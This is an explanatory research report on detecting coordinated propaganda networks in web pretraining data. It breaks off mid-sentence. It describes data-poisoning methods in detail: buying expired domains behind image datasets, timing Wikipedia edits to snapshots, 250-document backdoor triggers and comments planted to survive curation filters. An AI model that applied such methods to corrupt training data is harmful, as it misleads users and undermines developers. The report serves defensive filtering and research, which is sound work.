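# Using coordinated inauthentic behaviour detection to filter pretraining data

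## What coordinated inauthentic behaviour is and how a training corpus is made

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for groups of accounts working together on Facebook or Instagram while hiding who runs them. Academic researchers also use the term. Both they and the platforms have built methods to find such groups by looking for accounts that share the same links, post the same text or act at the same time more often than independent people would.

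Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers take mostly from crawls of the public web. An influence operation (an organised campaign to shape public opinion, often covert and often run by a state) can therefore reach people both through its own pages and through a model that trained on them. Developers already filter web text heavily, but their filters mostly judge one page at a time, while social media platforms' methods for detecting coordinated behaviour judge groups. No published study appears to have run those methods from start to finish on a training corpus, so the case for them rests on results from social media, some work with websites and inference from both.

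### The definition and its parts

Meta's public rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals". These assets are accounts, pages or groups, and the operators use them to deceive Meta or its users or to escape enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is an especially sophisticated form in which false identities are central and the operators take active steps to avoid detection or to pass as genuine.

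Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour has changed over the years. An early version required only several accounts or pages "working in concert", with fake accounts at the centre. A later version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has since dropped that condition. Its current list of forbidden deceptions also omits deception about the popularity of content, which earlier lists included. This omission matters to anyone borrowing the concept, because astroturfing (making a centrally organised campaign look like independent public support) is mainly a deception about popularity. The older, simpler core of the definition is more useful for web pages. It covers accounts or sites that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected.

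Falsehood is not part of any of these versions. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from authentic people. The company therefore acts on behaviour, whoever the actors are and whatever they say. A human or automated fact-checker would pass much of this material.

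The definition combines coordination, concealment and some idea of harm, and each can occur without the others. When the Associated Press or Reuters sends out a story, hundreds of newspapers may print it on the same day in nearly the same words. The papers don't hide their shared source, since the agency's name usually appears at the top of the article. A program that looked only for matching text and timing would flag all of those papers. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, add that alignment can also arise without an organiser, for instance when many people post about the same event. They therefore treat coordination and covertness as separate questions, and they recommend gathering several kinds of evidence because an outsider can seldom verify intent directly.

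Deception can be the work of one person. Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers now run "tarpits", programs that answer a crawler with an endless maze of machine-generated pages. A site owner can do this alone, and it works at least occasionally. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a page from one such program, Nepenthes, in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. A search for coordinated groups is unlikely to catch a lone site like this.

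Concealment is not always wrong. People living under a totalitarian government may have to hide their names, and Malkamäki and colleagues distinguish this from pretending to be somebody else.

Harm is the hardest part of the concept to carry over from social media to training data. On a platform, coordinated inauthentic behaviour harms readers by misleading them about who is speaking or how many people agree. Training text may not identify the account or site it came from, but a campaign can still distort how often a claim occurs in the corpus, in how many different contexts, and with how much contrary text beside it. A network of news sites under one owner, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, could do this without publishing anything that a fact-checker would reject.

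### One page's way into a corpus

Suppose a small news site publishes a 600-word article, and forty sites with the same hidden owner republish it, each under its own masthead. What happens to one of those copies?

A crawler has to fetch a web page before the page can enter a training corpus. Many corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that its foundation releases in periodic crawls. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's release contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, collected between August 7 and August 20. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive.

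The record of each fetch determines what kinds of evidence a later investigator can use. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows the record for a page from an Orlando radio station. It contains the page's address, the time of the fetch (16:47:32 on December 4, 2013), the server's network address and the server's full response, which consists of technical headers, including the name of the server software, followed by the page's HTML source code. Common Crawl also supplies two smaller versions of each crawl, one with the headers, links and other metadata and one with only plain text (*Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, Common Crawl, 2024). The foundation uses the links to build a web graph, whose nodes are sites and whose edges are hyperlinks between them. The graph for June to August 2026 has 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion edges.

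Next the article enters a curation pipeline, the sequence of filters that turns a crawl into a corpus. According to *FLUX* (2026), existing pipelines for Common Crawl differ in their details but have largely the same design. The Allen Institute for AI describes one of them unusually thoroughly in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open language model of the same name. The institute started with 104 crawls and 252.6 billion documents.

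A program called Resiliparse extracts the readable text from the HTML, in this case a headline and some paragraphs, and discards menus, scripts and layout. This removes nearly everything that could tie the article to its sister sites, because a shared advertising account, a common page template and the sidebar links are all in the source code.

Hand-written rules then drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves heavily, or contain common spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language and keeps only English, and further rules apply to individual sentences. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. An ordinary news article in decent English passes these steps unless its site is on the blocklist.

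In the next step, the pipeline removes duplicates, comparing documents with one another for the first time. It deletes exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. It then groups near-duplicates, which share most of their wording, such as the same article on several domains with different headers or footers. It keeps only the most recently crawled copy from each group. Finally, it cuts long repeated passages from the remaining documents. This leaves 9.7 billion documents in the pool.

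The forty copies have now probably become one. This defends against a lazy campaign by removing most of its volume. But the finished corpus no longer shows that forty sites carried the same text, which is what an investigator of coordinated behaviour would most want to know. The institute notes in *Olmo 3* that its method discards the number of duplicates, and regrets this for a reason unrelated to propaganda, which is that earlier research had found a high count to be a weak sign of good quality. A high count could therefore favour an article in a quality filter and count against it in a search for coordination. That search would have to happen before duplicates are removed, or use a saved list of which sites fell into which cluster.

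Two further classifiers give the surviving copy a topic label and a quality score. The quality classifier was trained on conversations with chatbots, other instruction data and explanations that Reddit users wrote for laypeople as examples of good text, and on a sample of ordinary filtered web pages as examples of bad text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. The score does not directly depend on who wrote the page or whether its claims are true. Zhang and colleagues tested several pipelines and likewise concluded that they keep documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct.

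The score also affects how many times a page appears in the training data. The institute divides the pool into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, discards the lower levels and repeats the highest up to seven times. So a propaganda article could be included several times because it is well written. Web pages make up about three quarters of the roughly six trillion tokens in the training mix (a token is a word or a piece of one).

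Other developers order the steps differently, and some run the quality classifier before removing duplicates. How much planted text gets through has to be measured.

### What a platform knows and a crawl does not

Meta's definition depends on common control, which a platform can look for in records that visitors can't see. These records include which account performed each action and when, to the second. They also include the network address and device used for each login, so the platform can notice when fifty supposed strangers share one phone. Some record actions that leave little trace on a public page, such as deletions, name changes and failed attempts to register.

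Little of this has a counterpart in a crawl. A crawl collects pages, and a page has no login. The author's name may appear in the text, but it may be invented. Commenters' usernames are also only text. The server's network address is a weak substitute for a login address, since thousands of unrelated sites may share a server through the same hosting company.

Timing is the information that a crawl preserves least well. The record gives the time when the crawler fetched the page, but the article may have been online for six minutes or six years by then. The HTML often includes a publication date, but *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, notes that Resiliparse does not extract these dates reliably, so the corpus's developers added a second program to extract them. Even a correctly extracted date may be false, because the site's owner chooses what to print.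 A page's first appearance in the archive proves that it existed by then, but crawls last about two weeks, so this date is far too coarse for methods that look for accounts acting within seconds or minutes of each other.

Anyone can download the crawl, whereas outside researchers depend on what platforms choose to share. The crawl also covers millions of sites that belong to no platform, and it preserves their source code, including shared templates and identifiers, and the links between them. This material is much more useful for finding connected sites than for finding connected people.

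### Why small amounts of text can matter

Data poisoning means placing text or images in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Two lines of research on it suggest that a campaign could affect even a corpus of trillions of tokens.

In the earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get material into a well-known dataset, and described two ways to do it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user of a list downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can replace its pictures for every later user. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. The researchers bought a few such domains for each dataset,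 served error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other route went through Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots developers usually train on. The program that makes the snapshots visits articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within half an hour. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit histories that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real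 attacker well below that figure.

Neither attack works the same way against Common Crawl. It archives the pages themselves, so someone who later buys a domain cannot alter the stored copy. But it has no volunteers to revert vandalism and no trusted earlier version to compare with.

The second line of research was about how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They increased the clean text in proportion to model size and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained the opening of a normal document,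 followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the model would write normally until it met the phrase and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Further experiments used an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

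How much a filter must remove depends on whether an attacker needs a share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. Removing nine tenths of the poison nearly solves the problem in the first case, but in the second, an attacker who plants 2,500 documents still has 250 left.

The result concerns only behaviour that a trigger activates, but people often apply it more broadly. It does not show that 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war or an election. The two cases probably differ in kind, because a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas a claim about a war appears alongside everything else written on the subject. Souly and colleagues also note that they studied a small set of backdoors and did not test whether these would survive realistic safety training after pretraining. When they continued training on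 clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to persuasion in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then measured which of the two the model preferred in new sentences. The planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens, and the models' preferences shifted. Much of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning, the ordinary later stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. Larger models lost more of it. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect, and the one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. For the largest model, the lowest dose works out at about 520,000 tokens, roughly the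 volume of Souly's 250 documents, and the highest at a hundred times that. These were small models choosing between brand names, so the size of the effect for political campaigns remains uncertain.

Carlini and colleagues raise one possible defence for a crawl of the general web, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. Forty sites with one hidden owner can produce that agreement with little effort, and no filter that assesses their articles one by one can detect that it is fake. But the sites may still share links, templates, wording or publishing habits that independent sites would not, so comparing groups of sources might reveal coordination that document-by-document filters miss.

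## Deciding which campaigns to look for

Many groups of websites act together. Newspaper chains share articles, franchises share page templates, and shops copy each other's product descriptions. Almost none of this is an influence operation, so a curator has to decide in advance which campaigns to look for. That choice determines whether to examine sites or passages of text, which languages to start with, and how to tell whether the search has worked.

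Few developers have described making this choice. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for 34 European languages. Tilde first used blocklists of propaganda sites of the kind that Latvia's media regulator bans. Anti-Ukrainian material remained, so the company sorted its Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Unlike the blocklists, which targeted particular publishers, the clustering selected documents by subject, so it presumably also removed independent Russian reporting on the war.

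Researchers have found that web crawls contain material from covert networks of sites, paid distributors of press releases and openly state-controlled media. The evidence that this material affects models varies a good deal between the three sources.

### Covert networks and paid press releases

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin sites that mostly translate and republish other pro-Kremlin sources. The most direct measurement of its presence in Common Crawl is *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the whole archive as of November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later.

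The site's setup helped crawlers get through its pages quickly. Its robots.txt file, which sets out where crawlers may go, points to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages. DFRLab also suspects that Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the domain as more valuable. Even so, the sitemap has grown much faster than the archived portion of the site, and 40,000 pages would make up less than 0.002% of a single monthly release.

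DFRLab then tried to find out whether propaganda gets from the archive into a model. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model released without the later training that produces a chatbot. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. If a model continues a long and specific article word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, and the Pravda network published most of its articles after that, so the test can't measure how much of Pravda's output models have absorbed.

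The model did reproduce some older material. In January 2023 RT, a Russian state broadcaster, published an article promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost verbatim. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any content from RRN, a news site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

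DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a text is in the training data. This is true in general, since developers filter what they take, but the test is weak evidence that Meta's filters stopped RRN. Models can recite only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurred many times. Carlini and colleagues estimate the share at about 1% for a model with six billion parameters, and it rises with model size. An article that Common Crawl captured once or twice could therefore have been in the training data without this method detecting it. The RT result is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the article partly from copies on other sites.

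Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that Google's threat analysts described in 2024. It distributes Chinese state media under new names, partly through sites that hide the connection. Common Crawl has indexed many of these sites, but their pages load the article text with JavaScript, which runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler saves the raw HTML without running JavaScript, so it didn't capture the articles. DFRLab checked several of the pages and found no article text in any of them. The use of JavaScript seems to have kept the network's propaganda out of training data.

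The same domains also carry press releases that clients pay to distribute, and these load without JavaScript. One, from the Chinese state's international broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary for the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War in 2023. The model reproduced this release almost word for word. When given company names, it also produced the phone numbers and web addresses from their announcements. DFRLab credits its image of the CGTN release to PR Newswire, a large commercial distributor, so the model may not have learned the text from Glassbridge.

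Paid distribution is hard to classify. A press release usually names its sponsor, so its origin is not secret. But when many sites run it among their news, a filter that counts independent sources will count each site separately, even if no editor chose to publish it.

The political texts the model could reproduce were an article RT had published under its own name and a release CGTN had openly paid for. It reproduced nothing from the covert sites. These were a handful of tests on one model, with a method that favours widely copied text, but they don't support the idea that concealment makes a source more likely to influence a model.

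DFRLab itself is more alarmed and expects the concentration of Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" later models' answers. It cites the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues, though that result concerned hidden triggers, not political opinions.

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

Public worry about Pravda comes more from tests of chatbots than from audits of crawls. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argued that the network probably aimed mainly to manipulate AI systems, not to reach human readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) recounts that this tactic became known as "LLM grooming". The network's small readership makes the theory plausible. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

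The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* gives the results. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

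A later audit found much lower figures. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues blame the difference largely on NewsGuard's methods. They say NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard also did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check. Their own audit covers 416 responses, but these come from only 13 questions in English, asked on a single day. The results also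 depended heavily on the chatbot. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its responses, well above the average, but never cited Pravda, while Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Neither 33% nor 5% is a reliable estimate of how often chatbots in general repeat Russian propaganda.

They also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues point to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. Their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation. All the Pravda citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions and to five questions about very specific claims, for example that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of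 questions.

This argument counts against a broad takeover of chatbots' answers, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. A network that translates everything it can find will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them, and its operators may be content with that. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they would then expect Pravda to concentrate more on obscure subjects. The motive matters less to a curator than the void. Forty pages may be most of what a corpus contains about a laboratory in Armenia, but only a tiny share of what it contains about NATO.

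Neither audit measured training data. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested can search the web while they answer, and the citations in NewsGuard's test suggest that most of its chatbots could too. A citation means that a search returned a Pravda page that day. In the passage of its report that Meduza quotes, NewsGuard refers to "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", although Meduza refers to training data in its headline. Common Crawl also held just 37 articles from the English site in November 2024, so models in use the following spring can hardly have learned much of Pravda's English output from it, though they may have learned some from other crawls.

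The remedies also differ. A company can block a domain from its chatbot's search results in an afternoon, but DFRLab warns that removing what a model learned in training means training it again. Even a perfectly filtered pretraining corpus would not stop a chatbot from finding Pravda through search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of search material alone, with no change to training, by giving four older models state media articles along with questions about disputed territories. The models' agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2.

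Search results and training data overlap in some places. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia source lists and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. The network's claims could therefore enter a corpus through a Wikipedia page, which a blocklist of Pravda domains would not remove.

### State media, open and disguised

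Li and colleagues also measured how much state media is in training data. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over each outlet. They found 118 million pages from 136 countries. In English alone, 8.26 million pages came from Russian outlets, all of them under state control.

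That is about two hundred times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, and the state media pages had already passed FineWeb's filters. The comparison is rough because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so the same article can appear again in the next one. Removing these repeats would shrink the whole collection from 118 million pages to 58 million. If the Russian figure shrank by a similar proportion, it would still be far larger than the Pravda figure.

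In their data, the share of English state media pages that came from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only modestly, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. Their share of state media pages has jumped since 2024 mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers and the number of pages from those outlets dropped several-fold.

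The labels also change over time. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. As a result, the United States appears as the largest source of English state media, with 58% of its 15.7 million pages in the controlled category. A curator who uses such a list to choose targets also accepts these judgements.

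State media make up a much larger share of the text in some languages than in English. In FineWeb-2, they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Somewhat more than half of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, come from controlled outlets.

The Chinese figure is less reassuring when one searches for wording instead of web addresses. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, in this way. They started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated. The first was about 530,000 articles from party and commercial newspapers, which earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second was about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

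Waight and colleagues compared these with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. They counted every five-word sequence in each document, then calculated the cosine similarity between the documents' counts. This measure is 0 when two documents share no sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. They treated a score of 0.2 or above as a match. For two equally long documents with no internal repetition, a score of 0.2 means that they share one sequence in five. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

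More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web address. The ratio fell to about 12 when they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way. That ratio is still large, and it is fairer because both shares come from matching wording.

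Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The list of official sites was probably incomplete, but a blocklist based on it would have missed nearly nine tenths of the matches. Most of the matching documents shared passages with a state text without being reprints of it, often because a page combined several items or because official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet. The 1.64% therefore measures how widely state wording has spread, and many of the pages it covers are not propaganda articles.

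To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state collections. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase and compared each continuation with the real second half. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as memorised, a rate at least as high as that for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Many of the state phrases are stock political formulas, so the test shows that the models had been trained on the language of the Chinese state, but not which sites it came from.

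The researchers then tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled news on similar topics that had no known script, and a third on ordinary documents from CulturaX. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the CulturaX version both answered that it is, while the scripted-news version answered that China is a democracy.

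Because the added articles came last in training, they probably had more influence than they would have had if mixed into a full corpus. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment evidence of a plausible mechanism.

Their final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government compared with the English ones. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation could have other causes. But it fits the Chinese experiments, and it held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison.

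The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, and much higher rates of memorisation than in the earlier tests. The old and new memorisation rates are not quite comparable. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The scoring program now also checks for the expected ending anywhere in the output, which gives a longer answer more chances to match.

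None of this requires anyone to have targeted AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models in the past, but predicts that they will try in future. Governments publish a great deal of free text for their own reasons, and web crawlers collect it.

Borrowing the platforms' methods is a problem because coordinated inauthentic behaviour involves concealment, and RT does not hide its identity. A detector that worked perfectly by that definition would miss RT and most of the 8.26 million Russian pages, and would instead flag networks whose effect on models is so far unproven. The scripted Chinese articles do involve hidden coordination that a detector should find, because a reader of a commercial newspaper has no way to know that the government wrote the story. A list of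 addresses is enough to identify openly state-controlled outlets, but it is harder to find their text once other sites have copied it without saying where it came from.

### Writing down a target

A usable target can be short. It needs to state who is behind the material (the actor), what the curator will flag (the unit), what would go wrong if it stayed in the corpus (the harm), and where to look first (the language). The cases above might look like this:

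| Case | Actor | Unit | Harm | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Operators of a covert pro-Kremlin network | Domain | Many sites appear to confirm a claim independently | English, then the other editions one by one |
| Scripted Chinese news | China's Publicity Department | Passage that matches a known script | Official wording dominates political topics and loses its source | Chinese |
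| Open state media | Outlets under a named level of state control | Domain | One government supplies much of a language's text | Uyghur, Belarusian and others with little web text |
| Paid press releases | The client who pays for distribution | Every copy of a release | Advertising counts as independent reporting | English |

Defining the actor too loosely can ruin a search. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network using a list of 306 domains and reported millions of propaganda documents, including thousands from 2013. But about a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak, and long-established news outlets in both Ukraine and Slovakia have "Pravda" in their names. The list probably included these outlets, in which case a filter based on it would delete Ukrainian journalism along with Russian propaganda. Brandizzi's own analysis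 classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

Some developers judge documents by their content, regardless of who published them. The team behind Lapa LLM, a Ukrainian model, scored its training documents for signs of propaganda and disinformation. This approach can catch a copied article on an unknown site, which a list of domains cannot. But it can miss a calm, accurate-sounding article whose only fault is that forty sites with the same owner published it.

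The unit of detection, whether a domain or a single passage, deserves the most thought because it limits what any later method can find. Evidence of common control, such as shared links or hosting, can identify a group of domains. Graf and colleagues investigated another route, in which outsiders plant text in the comments of ordinary websites. Evidence of common control doesn't help there, because the sites' owners have nothing to do with the campaign. The curator has to flag the planted passage and keep the rest of the page.

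## Measuring what existing filters let through

Suppose a curator has 1,000 known propaganda pages from a crawl, and a new detector flags 900 of them. If the existing filters already remove 950, the detector can catch at most 50 more, and it will catch almost none if those 50 are the kind it tends to miss. So the curator should first run the known pages through the existing filters, count how many remain after each step, and test any new detector only on the pages that remain at the end.

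The count also needs to be compared with one for honest sites, because filters delete most of the web for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as language, length or repetition. A campaign that loses 90% of its pages may have lost no larger a share than honest sites did.

In 2026, Graf and colleagues measured what existing filters let through for planted comments, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Neither team tracked a political campaign, so applying their results to one is an inference.

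### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues call their analysis HalfLife. It estimates the probability that text planted by an outsider on a web page reaches the finished corpus, as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to what got through the step before.

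To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To test extraction, they edited archived pages rather than posting on live sites. They replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran Resiliparse, the text extractor used for Olmo 3. The planted text remained after extraction in 71.9% of cases.

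They then applied Olmo 3's filters. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. A duplicate filter made no difference. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

That is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. A comment on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. Much of the loss has little to do with the comment, since the English filter alone removes more than half of the pages it processes.

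Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between this rate and the 5.5%. This is unsurprising, because the filters score whole documents and 37 words at the bottom of an article seldom change the score. The 5.5% is probably close to the survival rate of the host pages, whatever their comments say.

The 0.13% figure is probably too high for a real campaign. The 3.4% counts pages with comments, including many where a stranger can't simply post one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with commenting software, 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. If the same share held for the main sample, the figure for anonymous comments would be about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some of these comments, and an archived page doesn't show what they stopped.

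The result also comes from one pipeline, so a developer with a different extractor would have to repeat the measurement. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and applied identical filters to the output. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so under more than one extractor. The choice of extractor matters for comments in particular, because Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, is designed to capture them, while jusText, which Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses, is designed mainly to keep full sentences.

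The usual quality scores also don't separate comments by people from comments by machines. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers combined YouTube comments into longer documents and passed them through standard curation filters. A classifier of educational value gave similarly low scores to the human-written and machine-written text.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

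Carlini and colleagues described an attack on Wikipedia snapshots, and Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* pool, or 0.067%. An attacker therefore seems able to reach about twice as many documents through comments as through Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

But the two percentages have different denominators. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after most of the filtering. Comparing the number of documents is fairer. Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion documents, and 0.13% of these is about 330 million. If deduplication removed three quarters of them, as it did for the web pool as a whole, some 80 million would remain, or about twelve times the number from Wikipedia.

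Both numbers describe how much an attacker could reach in principle. In practice, nobody could comment on every page that has a comment section, or time an edit to every Wikipedia article. HalfLife measures how exposed training corpora are to planted comments, but it is still unknown how many of the comments already in them belong to campaigns.

### A route that failed

Graf and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could put text on sites they don't own through programmatic advertisements, which ad networks place on pages automatically. They found no text advertisements among more than a million ad units on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% of the units were empty placeholders, because the advertisement itself loads by JavaScript after the page opens.

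They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs JavaScript. Most of the slots filled, but about three quarters of the units displayed their content in frames from another domain, which the host page can't read. Another 5.6% put text into the page, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

JavaScript also kept Glassbridge's articles out of Common Crawl. The test excluded sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and includes in the page itself, so it doesn't show that paid press releases are kept out.

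### What the surviving text does to a model

Text that reaches a corpus may still have little effect. In the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, a model's score was how often it found a completion favouring the promoted brand more likely than the same completion with the brand names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when trained on clean text and 71.5% at the highest dose, a shift of 19 points. Its shifts at all three doses, in percentage points, were:

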